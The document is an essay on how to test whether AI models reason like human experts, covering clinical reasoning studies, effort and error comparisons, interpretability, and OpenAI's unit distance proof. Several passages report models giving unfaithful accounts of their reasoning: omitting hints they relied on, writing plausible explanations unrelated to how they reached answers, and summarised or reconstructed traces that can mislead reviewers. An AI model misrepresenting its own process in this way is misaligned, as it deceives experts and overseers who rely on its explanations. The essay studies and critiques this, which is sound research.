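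The reversal also requires the matching model to describe its process accurately. If it reasons like a doctor but writes up the textbook version, as doctors do, experts will endorse it as often as they endorse the imitator, and the ratio will be 1. Experts who recorded their own work beforehand should be less prone to the mistake. An organiser can also check whether experts regularly prefer foils to faithful records of how their colleagues solved the same cases.

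### Where the rates could come from

Showing experts foils, explanations known to come from a different process, gives an estimate of how often they endorse such reasoning. An experiment by Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, suggests a source of foils. Commercial models answered 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without a line that named the correct option. With the hint, ChatGPT-5 went from 92 right answers to 100 and Claude 4.1 Opus from 86 to 100. The hint was very probably why the models got those additional 8 and 14 questions right, yet ChatGPT's explanations almost never mentioned hints. A clinician who read its explanation for one of those 8 questions would find a medical argument for the right answer, but the model had probably not used that argument to reach it.

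The result depends heavily on the choice of foils. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), people rated from 1 to 5 how much an explanation read like reasoning for the answer it came with. Models' ordinary chains of thought scored 4.7, and explanations written to persuade scored 4.4 and 4.6. Explanations that were empty or belonged to something else scored about 1.9. If an organiser used only this last kind as foils, experts would reject nearly all of them and the likelihood ratio would look very high. The ratio might be close to 1 with persuasive foils, which a real model that works differently from a clinician is much more likely to resemble.

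The other rate, how often experts endorse a process that does match, is harder to measure because nobody has a language model known to reason like a clinician. Two imperfect substitutes are recordings of colleagues and a program written to follow the clinicians' recorded strategy, with each step turned into a sentence. Medicine also lacks a good way to sort existing models into those that reason like clinicians and those that don't, since *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's internal reasoning with what it wrote.

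Small samples add uncertainty. If clinicians endorsed 34 of 40 colleagues' accounts and 24 of 40 foils, the rates would be 85% and 60%, as in the first example. But the true ratio of these rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.07 to 1.88, so one endorsement might justify a belief as low as 31% or as high as 45%.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

The numbers above are made up, and a review that reported "38%" based on them would make guesswork look scientific. But stating the rates makes explicit an assumption that anyone who offers an endorsement as evidence already makes, that experts endorse matching models more often than others.

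A bound on one rate can also be enough to limit how much an endorsement should change your mind. If experts endorse at least half of the models that reason differently from humans, the likelihood ratio can't be more than 2, because the endorsement rate for models that do reason like humans can't exceed 100%. Someone who starts out 30% confident that a model reasons like humans should then be at most 46% confident after one endorsement.

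Courts have faced the same problem with forensic examiners, who compare two hairs or two bullets and declare a match. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck 80 of its own hair matches and found that in 11% of them the hairs came from different people. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), concluded that without measured error rates, an examiner's statement that two samples are alike "has no probative value." PCAST held that neither long experience nor agreement within the profession could replace tests in which many examiners judge samples of known origin. The US Department of Justice rejected the claim that only such tests can validate a method.

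PCAST's phrase is right for a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case, but too strong as a general rule. A likelihood ratio that hasn't been measured may not be 1, so a hospital deciding whether to investigate a model further can reasonably give an endorsement a little weight. The more often the hospital thinks clinicians would say the same about a good imitation, the less weight the endorsement deserves.

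## Tests of reasoning that do not rely on an expert's impression

Clinicians may approve of a model that writes like a clinician, however it works. But a model whose process has nothing in common with theirs is much less likely to need the most work on the cases they find hardest, fail where they fail, and change its judgement in response to the same facts. Researchers can measure all three without asking anyone whether a reasoning trace seems familiar.

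### A program and a student, line by line

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made an early comparison of this kind around 1960. Their program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation didn't yet apply, making it apply became a new goal.

*GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961) compares a student's remarks while solving a logic problem with the record of GPS's operations on the same problem. Newell and Simon asked the student to think aloud while using a set of rules to turn one logical expression into another. Both the student and GPS rejected a rule that would have deleted half of the expression, because the target needed a letter from each half. But the student then rewrote both halves at once, and later decided that it would have been better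 to rewrite only the left one. GPS could work on only one half at a time and had no way to reconsider a step like that.

In their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, Newell and Simon used puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. One solver might start in the rightmost column, where D + D is 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column, L + L + 1, then makes R odd. Another solver might start near the left, where O + E gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9. Both would reach the same solution, but the order of their remarks as they work shows which strategy each used. Newell and Simon wrote a program of 14 if-then rules that reproduced most of one student's recorded steps.

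This kind of comparison can support the claim that two strategies match, and it shows exactly where they differ. Its main weakness is that Newell and Simon wrote the 14 rules after studying the student's recording, so the fit was partly a result of how they made the rules. A stricter test would have been to predict the same student's steps on a new puzzle. The method also doesn't transfer directly to language models, because GPS's record listed the operations it had performed, whereas a model's trace may not show how it reached its answer. The other tests therefore use the amount of text a model writes, its answers and its internal activity, without assuming that the trace is true.

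### Which problems take the most work

In 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed people's answers to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens in the traces instead of timing them, because a model's running time depends on its hardware. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens. People took the longest and the models used the most tokens on the ARC challenge, where the task is to work out how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the same change to a new grid.

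*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between people's times and DeepSeek R1's token counts, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation averaged 0.57 within problem types and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven types. The 0.57 is more informative because it rests on hundreds of problems, while the 0.97 rests on only seven points.

Two quite different methods can still find the same problems hard. Suppose one person looks for a name in an alphabetical list by reading from the top, and another opens the list in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats:

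| Names in the list | Most steps, reading from the top | Most steps, halving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 14 |

If we take logarithms, as Hu and Wang do with times and tokens, the correlation between the last two columns is above 0.99. But the methods differ in how fast the work grows. When the list is ten times as long, one person needs ten times as many steps, while the other needs only three or four more steps.

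Researchers therefore also look at which features of a problem add work. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as two-digit ones, although people took longer over the two-digit ones. But Hu and Wang looked at more arithmetic problems and found that GPT-OSS models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit clearly slowed people down when the problem was in numerals but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern. Vankov and colleagues used only 12 problems, so Hu and Wang's result seems more reliable on this point.

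Another finding by Vankov and colleagues is harder to rebut. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks when they varied the length of the model's traces or, in one condition, removed them. If a model can do without its trace, the trace's length can't reflect the work needed to reach the answer. The researchers suspect that the training data paired harder problems with longer demonstrations, so the model learned how long a solution to a hard problem usually is.

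Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this problem with items whose logical form gives no clue to their difficulty. One item says that Alec works at a renaissance fair and that later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." It then asks whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The correct answer is that his phone rang. Arthur gave 160 such items to eight models and 120 people, each of whom answered 40. Longer items took people longer, so he removed the effect of length. The remaining correlations between people's response times and the models' token counts ran from 0.20 to 0.55. The lowest was for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, but DeepSeek R1's 0.33 wasn't significantly higher. Even without clues from logical form, a model could have learned that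 certain subjects or phrasings tend to come with long answers.

The match also depends on what one compares. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the MIT data, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' traces were longer when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early, while the models kept writing. The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning problems but mixed for relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors. The data also include only one attempt per model at each problem, so the successful and failed traces being compared come from different models.

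An effort test can show that the same features make problems hard for people and models. It can rule out a strategy whose work would grow differently from the measured effort, but it doesn't identify the considerations or strategy that people or models used. It can also detect differences that readers might miss. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which researchers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's traces. The smaller models' traces kept the form of the originals, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the reasoning models.

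### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared method than shared right answers, because every sound method produces right answers. Suppose a clinician and a model each get 80 of 100 cases right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about four cases. If they are both wrong on 12, they agree on whether a case comes out right or wrong 84% of the time, against 68% expected by chance, and Cohen's kappa is 0.5.

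Arthur found a strong overlap of this kind. People chose the right explanation 78.8% of the time on average. They scored 82.5% on items that DeepSeek R1 got right and 47.8% on items it got wrong, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. He takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning about the problems rather than recalling memorised answers. That is plausible, but some of these items may have been ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer, in which case people and models would both do badly whatever their methods. Each item also had only two options, so everyone who got it wrong gave the same wrong answer.

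To learn whether two errors have the same cause, a tester needs questions that can be answered wrongly in several ways. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton studied this in schoolchildren's subtraction in the 1970s. Some children take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so they answer 45 to 52 − 17, and 44 to 74 − 38. The correct answer to the first problem, 35, fits any correct method, but the two wrong answers together point to one particular procedure. The same two errors from a model would be good evidence that it shares the children's strategy on such problems.

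In medicine, a tester could record which wrong diagnosis each clinician and each model gives. Cases that are hard for everyone will produce some overlap, so the tester should also run a program that works differently, such as a simple scoring formula. If a model reasons as clinicians do, its errors should resemble theirs more than the formula's errors do.

### Changing one fact

A tester can also alter a single fact in a case and see how the answer moves. The Plymouth researchers inferred doctors' judgement policies from ratings of many patients, but a few well-chosen pairs of cases can be enough to tell rival strategies apart. A sepsis model might consider age only after finding two signs of inflammation, add signs and age into one score, or check for the signs alone. The tester lowers a patient's age from 72 to 40 and leaves everything else alone:

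| Strategy | Patient with two signs | Patient with one sign |
|---|---|---|
| Signs first, then age | Risk estimate falls | No change |
| One combined score | Risk estimate falls | Risk estimate falls |
| Signs only | Risk estimate doesn't change | No change |

Distinguishing all three requires both patients. The model should answer each version several times, because its answers vary, and should see each version in a new conversation, so that it can't compare them. Different clinicians should get the two versions for the same reason.

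The *script concordance test*, which medical schools have used for decades, tests clinical judgement. Each question describes a patient and a working diagnosis, then adds a new fact, and the test-taker judges whether that fact makes the diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia might learn that the chest X-ray is clear. Experts often disagree on these questions, so the scoring usually gives partial credit. If six of ten panel members answer "less likely," three "unchanged" and one "much less likely," those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

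In 2025, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues put 750 of these questions to ten language models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that they compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5%. The best models matched or beat students on several of the tests but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

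About 30% of the questions added a fact that shouldn't have changed the diagnosis. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, clinicians recognised these facts as irrelevant, but the models treated them as important about 90% of the time. McCoy said the newer reasoning models were especially prone to this mistake. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although it usually did better on medical benchmarks.

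A model that revises a diagnosis over an irrelevant fact is using something that clinicians ignore, so the revision is direct evidence about which considerations the model uses. An expert who reads a trace could miss this kind of difference. McCoy worries that models "will explain a mistake in a way that makes you agree with them."

The overall scores are harder to interpret. The reasoning models chose extreme answers too often, and a model would lose points for this even if it weighed the facts as clinicians do. A tester could check for this by scoring only the direction of each change. These models are also old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. In 2026, however, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reported a related weakness in 21 models, which had improved at diagnosis with full information but still did poorly at listing possible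 diagnoses when information was missing.

Hudon et al. (2025) were more favourable, concluding that trained models can "reliably simulate expert clinical reasoning" in script concordance tests. They were interested in using AI to design the tests and give students feedback. A model can do both well without revising its own judgements the way a panel of experts would.

Changing what a logic problem is about should not change how anyone answers it. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) describes tests that make this kind of change. For example, "All roses need water, all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" is invalid, but its conclusion is true and many people accept the argument. Both people and models reasoned more accurately when the logical answer fitted what they knew of the world. A system that only applied the rules of logic would not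 show this pattern, so the result rules out one way a model might differ from people, but it does not show whether the models' errors arise in the same way as people's.

Changing a cue and measuring effort together can reveal more than doing either alone. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines small changes in how a program presents a choice, such as selecting one option in advance. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to these changes, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost about three times as much when an option was preselected. People often accept such a default to avoid having to think. So even if a person and a model choose the same option, the default may have reduced the person's effort and increased the model's.

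### Predicting the next answer

If a model reasons like the expert who endorsed it, the expert should be able to predict its answers to new cases. To test this, the expert reads a set of the model's traces, then gets new cases without the model's answers and writes down both their own answer and the one they expect from the model.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues similarly tested whether models' explanations help a reader predict their other answers. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The model may well answer that they can't, in which case its explanation misdescribed how it reached its answer about eagles. They found that more plausible explanations did not predict a model's other answers any better.

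The expert's score for predicting the model's answers needs a baseline. Suppose the clinician and the sepsis model agree on 85 of 100 new cases. A clinician who had never read a trace would predict 85 answers correctly by assuming the model would answer as they do. If the clinician who endorsed the model predicts 86, they have learned almost nothing from the traces. If they correctly predict the model's answers in 12 of the 15 cases where they disagree with it, they understand the model quite well, but part of what they understand is how it differs from them.

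The test therefore counts against an endorsement if the clinician fails to predict the model's answers, or predicts them only by departing from their own judgement. If the clinician succeeds by using their own judgement, that supports the claim that the model shares their considerations and strategy, provided the cases are ones where rival strategies give different answers.

### What internal analysis can establish

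Anthropic's addition study showed that researchers can sometimes find a model's strategy without relying on the model's account of it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a related experiment that is closer to clinical work. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had upper abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model chose disturbed vision.

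The researchers found internal activity that represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although neither the question nor the answer named it. When they suppressed that activity, the model asked instead about a symptom that fitted a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. So the model had formed a likely diagnosis and used it to choose what to ask, much as the designers of NEOMYCIN thought physicians do. The intervention tested this explanation, which an expert who read only the answer could only have guessed.

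Internal analysis can also identify more abstract procedures. Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how models continue patterns, such as completing "lamp, stone" with "lamp" after seeing examples like "cup, tree, cup." They found one stage that converts the words to abstract variables, a second that predicts which variable comes next, and a third that retrieves the matching word. This is evidence about strategy because the same stages operate on new words.

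Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even where it works, other paths may contribute to the same answer, and the model may use a different strategy on another prompt. The faster methods of 2026 mainly detect where a trace is unfaithful and don't map a whole line of reasoning.

Internal analysis also describes only the model. To claim process alignment, researchers need evidence that people use the same strategy, and they can't suppress one diagnosis in a clinician's mind to see which question the clinician asks next. To study clinicians, they have to rely on recordings and on tests like the ones above. A good plan is to work out the clinicians' strategy from their behaviour first, then look inside the model for the intermediate conclusions that strategy requires.

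### Why one passed test is weak evidence

Passing one of these tests doesn't show which process a model uses, because many processes could produce the same pattern of effort, errors and answers. An expert's endorsement has the same flaw, and psychologists have always had this problem when studying people. But some tests can rule out more rival explanations than others.

Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had almost no chance of exposing a flaw in it. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) explains this principle. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that researchers who compare neural networks with people often give it too little thought.

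Vankov and colleagues give the example of Centaur, a language model that its developers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments and offered as a guide for theories of the mind. Centaur predicted people's behaviour well. Critics later gave it a digit-span test, in which people hear a list of digits and repeat it. Most adults can repeat about seven digits, but Centaur repeated 256 without a mistake. More data of the kind it was trained on would probably never have revealed this difference from people.

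Several such tests are stronger than one because a process that imitates people in one respect need not imitate them in the others. Suppose that a model that reasons like clinicians would pass each of four tests 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass each 50% of the time. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. One pass would raise a belief of 30% to 44%, and four would raise it to 82%:

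$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 1.8^4 \approx 4.5$$

These rates are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the tests give false passes for separate reasons. If the model had seen all the cases in training, it might pass all four tests for that reason alone, and four passes would be little more evidence than one. Passing effort tests on four sets of arithmetic problems would likewise add less evidence than passing an effort test, an error test, a cue-change test and a prediction test.

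### How well experts match one another

A reasonable standard is that a model should agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, since experts don't always agree. If two clinicians agree on 70 of 100 cases on average and the model agrees with a clinician on 66, the model falls slightly short of that average. But it is still within the normal range for clinicians if the least typical one agrees with the others on 61.

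Researchers often compare a model with the majority of a panel instead. This can be misleading unless they treat the humans the same way. A majority vote removes individual slips, so a clinician may agree with the majority more often than with any one colleague. To make the comparison fair, researchers can take each clinician out of the panel in turn and compare both that clinician and the model with the majority of the rest.

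The meaning of a model's score depends on how much experts agree with one another. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, physicians' primary diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis for 109 of 120 patients, or 90.8%. The models matched it far less often, with ChatGPT-5.2 at 65.0%, Microsoft Copilot at 63.3% and Gemini 3 Flash at 48.3%. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, ChatGPT matched the majority of experts in 33 of 40 cases, or 82.5%, but the experts agreed only moderately among themselves, so an individual orthodontist might have done no better.

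Both studies compared answers, so they tested the weakest kind of match. The same standard applies to process. In an effort test, researchers can split the people into two groups and measure how well one group's times predict the other's. A correlation of 0.57 between people and a model is impressive if the two groups correlate at 0.60, but much less so if they correlate at 0.95. In a cue-change test, researchers can compare the model's shift with the spread of clinicians' shifts, and in a prediction test, they can measure how well a clinician predicts a colleague's answers.

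A model can easily fall within the human range when experts hardly agree at all, because almost any answer it gives will resemble one of theirs. *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning* deals with this by separating controversial cases from those on which most clinicians agreed, which are the better test. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched pooled clinician opinion most often overall, at 69.1%, and did particularly well on the cases with high agreement. Grok-3 did best on the controversial ones.

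## Mathematicians on the unit distance proof of 2026

When a model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in May 2026, mathematicians outside the company couldn't run any of these tests on it because OpenAI had not released it. They had a proof, which they could check line by line, and an edited account of how the model had found it. One of them called the proof very "human", while others thought that few people would have persisted with such an unpromising approach.

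### Nine dots and a conjecture

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains the problem with a small example. The task is to arrange nine dots on paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly an inch apart. With neighbours an inch apart, a straight line gives eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Mathematicians want to know how fast the maximum number of such pairs grows as the number of dots increases.

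In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs of dots an inch apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a grid with a fifth of an inch between neighbours. A dot in the middle is an inch from the four dots five steps away along its row or column, and from the eight dots three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős got about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs from $n$ dots, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of dots.

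Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed $\delta > 0$, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among $n$ dots would stay below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ was large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$, there are ever larger sets of dots with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs. The original proof gives no value for $\delta$. Will Sawin of Princeton then made every step explicit and sharpened the proof, and Computational Complexity (2026) reports that he reached $\delta = 0.014114$.

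Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from larger systems called number fields, which belong to a different branch of mathematics. These numbers form a grid in a space of many dimensions, and projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives the new arrangement of dots.

### What the mathematicians read

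OpenAI privately asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, then published a shorter version of it, with comments from each of the nine authors. By that point the work existed in four forms:

| Text | Who produced it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | The model | OpenAI |
| Proof file | The model, after which people improved the exposition using Codex | Everyone |
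| Published chain of thought | Two human experts using Codex, from the original | Everyone |
| Companion proof | The nine mathematicians, from the proof file | Everyone |

OpenAI (2026) described the published chain of thought as "abridged." Scientific American reported at the time that no outside expert had seen the original output.

People changed the mathematics as well as the wording in the companion proof. The model's argument had to control how a set of prime numbers behaved in its number fields. After reading it, Sawin realised that a single prime was enough, and Alon and colleagues call the original "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. Because the companion proof includes this simplification, anyone who uses it to judge the model's reasoning is partly judging Sawin's.

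The published chain of thought does little to explain another difference. The model built its number fields in a tower, using extensions tied to the prime 3, although extensions tied to the prime 2 are a little simpler to write down. Alon and colleagues looked for the reason but found only one line, which mentions possible "nuisances" with the simpler kind, and they call the reason unclear. Perhaps the model wrote out its reasons and the editors cut them, or perhaps it never wrote any, but only someone with the original text could check.

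### The human proof and the search for it

The number theorist Arul Shankar had not come across the problem before he saw the solution. In his comment for Alon and colleagues, he identifies two changes to Erdős's approach. Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, whereas the model varied the number system and kept the primes fixed. Shankar says this change of perspective is familiar in some areas of number theory. The model also took its number systems from a tower in which each contains the one before, which he says is much less common in this sort of problem. He still considers the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious.

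That is a judgement about the finished argument and how close its ideas are to ones mathematicians already use. Shankar is well placed to make it, and it doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. The specialists who approved MYCIN's prescriptions could similarly judge the drugs without knowing how the program had chosen them.

Shankar separately discusses the chain of thought, which he says consists mostly of attempts to build a counterexample. He says the model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics until it reached the crucial one, in a paragraph that starts "Suppose optimistically that," and then worked methodically towards the proof. He takes this as evidence of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions.

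This describes a process, but Shankar doesn't call it human. He was also reading an edited text, and editing can easily change the features he mentions. According to Scientific American, the model produced hundreds of pages. If the editors removed long calculations that led nowhere, the search would look brisker than it was. If they shortened the attempts to prove Erdős right more than the attempts to prove him wrong, the model would seem more inclined to look for counterexamples than it was.

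The model's willingness to doubt Erdős might also have come from the prompt. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods or the prompts people wrote. Scientific American reports that the company asked the model whether Erdős was right. If the wording leaned towards "no", that willingness came partly from whoever wrote the prompt.

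Alon and colleagues point to a more specific resemblance. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, has long worked on problems like this one and has remarked that they are closely connected to deep questions in algebraic geometry and number theory. The model's chain of thought contains a similar insight, that the best arrangements might come from algebraic numbers of enormous degree and that number fields were therefore worth examining. This is better evidence than a general impression because a specific idea is important in both Alon's remarks and the model's text. But Alon has published on the unit distance problem, so the model may have learned the idea from him or from people he influenced.

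The two statements closest to claiming process alignment come from OpenAI's own staff. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician there, told Scientific American that it was amazing to have a machine return "something which really resembles how I work." Unlike the outside mathematicians, he may have seen the original output. But he compares an output with a way of working and doesn't say how they are similar. The similarity could be in the ideas, the order in which the model tried them, or just the way it wrote them up.

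Sébastien Bubeck claimed more broadly that the model reasons as a human would, but his only argument was that neither uses Lean. He told Scientific American that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician," which is mainly praise for its performance.

### Patience beyond what people manage

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample. In his comment for Alon and colleagues, he says he considered number fields whose degree, roughly their number of dimensions, stayed within a limit. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea scary. It is hard to keep any intuition for what is happening, and such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

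Sawin explains why a person trying this approach would find little encouragement. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix a number field and take more and more of its points, but Sawin finds that this gives the same bound as Erdős's whichever field one picks. A mathematician who tried a field of degree 4 and then one of degree 6 would see no improvement, and so no reason to try degree 100. The model's construction instead keeps a fixed limit on the size of the points and lets the degree grow forever, and the number of pairs at unit distance exceeds that of Erdős's grid only in this case.

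Tsimerman therefore gave up on an idea that the model kept pursuing. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. His comment is the closest this case has to a human record of work on the problem. He is recalling a particular attempt, and people tend to report those more accurately than their general habits, but he wrote about it after seeing the answer.

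Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, thinks a human would have needed an unlikely combination of qualities to find the proof. They would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough about towers of fields to complete it. He credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and knowledge of a vast range of techniques.

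Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes that the experts who studied the AI's solution would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them. A column from the Mathematical Association of America similarly credits the model with working on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and making a considerable effort with known methods. On this view, a person with the same assumption and enough time might have worked in much the same way. Tsimerman's failed attempt counts a little against Wood's belief, but he was one person and didn't try for long. Nobody can test her belief now that everyone in the field knows the answer.

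Outsiders could learn more about the model's strategy from its other attempts at the problem. OpenAI measured how often its models succeed with different amounts of computation, and Understanding AI reports that even with the most computation, the model solves the problem only about half the time. The published chain of thought comes from one successful attempt. If the model also turned to number fields early in its failed attempts and then made a technical mistake, it would seem to have a stable approach to the problem. If it tried unrelated ideas until it ran out of computation, the successful attempt may owe more to luck.

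Daniel Litt, also at Toronto, contrasts how people and AI come to work on problems. He says a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from "trawling through entire problem lists." OpenAI was testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but people chose to use the model that way. Litt's contrast is therefore mostly about how companies use their models, and is little evidence of how a model reasons once it has a problem. Testing on a collection does affect how representative the proof is, because the experts read the model's work on a problem that turned out to suit it.

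### Thought behind the written steps

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, wondered whether the model could still lack some ability that mathematicians have. He proposes to measure how hard a proof is by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it, with adjustments for the time this would take and how surprising the hints are. For this proof, the hints might begin like this:

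- Look for a counterexample.
- Take the best known construction and generalise it.
- Try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes within a fixed size.

Sawin suggested the last of these, and thought a mathematician would still have real work to do after receiving it. Gowers guessed that the full list of hints would be fairly short. He thought people could keep an advantage on proofs that need many hints only if AI searches through possible hints much less efficiently than they do. He saw no obvious sign of such inefficiency in the chain of thought, but added that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step the model presents.

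Gowers offers this only as a possibility. If he is right, a line that looks like a mathematician's good guess could come from a large search that no reader can see, which is not the strategy an expert would have used. Editing could have the same effect, since a summary that leaves out 50 bad guesses makes the remaining one look inspired.

Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, could disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. Researchers could also use hints to compare the strategies of mathematicians and models without relying on the model's reasoning trace. They could give both the same hints on problems whose solutions are not yet widely known and see which ones help. If both get stuck at the same points and the same hints help both continue, that would be evidence that their strategies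 match.

Tsimerman also warns that it is always tempting to "look at a completed proof and declare it obvious." An expert who knows how the argument ends can see why each step is there, and may forget how unlikely they were to take a step that now feels natural. Litt calls the solution "quite clever and natural," yet it never occurred to Gowers, who had given the problem some thought, to try to disprove the conjecture.

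### What kind of match the comments support

An inference to process alignment rests on three assumptions. The best supported here is that the trace is faithful, because the solution took hundreds of pages. A model that needs that much text is probably using it as working memory, so the original text very likely carried much of the reasoning. But the public has only a summary, and OpenAI alone can check whether that summary is faithful to the original.

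The experts' accounts of their own reasoning are barely relevant here, because most of them had little work of their own to compare with the proof. Shankar and Wood had never heard of the problem before, and Litt had little experience with it. When such a reader calls the proof human, they must be comparing it with mathematicians' work in general. No one tested whether these readers would notice a mismatch with human reasoning. Alon and colleagues set out to verify the proof and reflect on it, without contrasting proofs for comparison or records of humans conducting the same search.

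The mathematicians' comments support the view that the proof rests on considerations experts share, since number theorists know and use its ideas. The chain of thought gives some reason to believe that the same considerations led the model to the proof. There is much less evidence that the model and mathematicians use the same strategy, and the comments by Bloom and Tsimerman suggest an important difference in how long each will pursue an idea that shows no sign of working.

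Wood's complaint about missing credits is a reason for caution even about the considerations. The model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. When a human author leaves out such a citation, mathematicians assume the author didn't know the work and had the idea independently, because professional norms require people to cite what influenced them. That assumption fails for a model that has in some sense read everything. Victor Wang, another of the nine authors, thinks the chain of thought probably indicates that the model used results by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. If so, the trace showed an influence that the proof left out, as traces often did in Young's tests with planted hints.

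None of this affects whether the theorem is true. Litt says he quickly convinced himself that the solution was correct, and the companion version is only a few pages long. Sawin could improve the result without knowing how the model had reached it. But Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

### Ten summaries for 372 problems

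OpenAI's later releases gave readers much more mathematics but little more evidence of how its models produced it. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presented solutions by an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the solutions came with a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from its unpublished traces. He called this a decent level of transparency but wanted to see the prompts.

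A reconstruction of this kind is an explanation written after the fact. It has a better basis than Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, because the model could draw on its earlier text. But the model selected what to include, and a reader would find a tidy story of discovery plausible. An expert who endorsed the reconstruction would be approving the model's description of its own earlier text.

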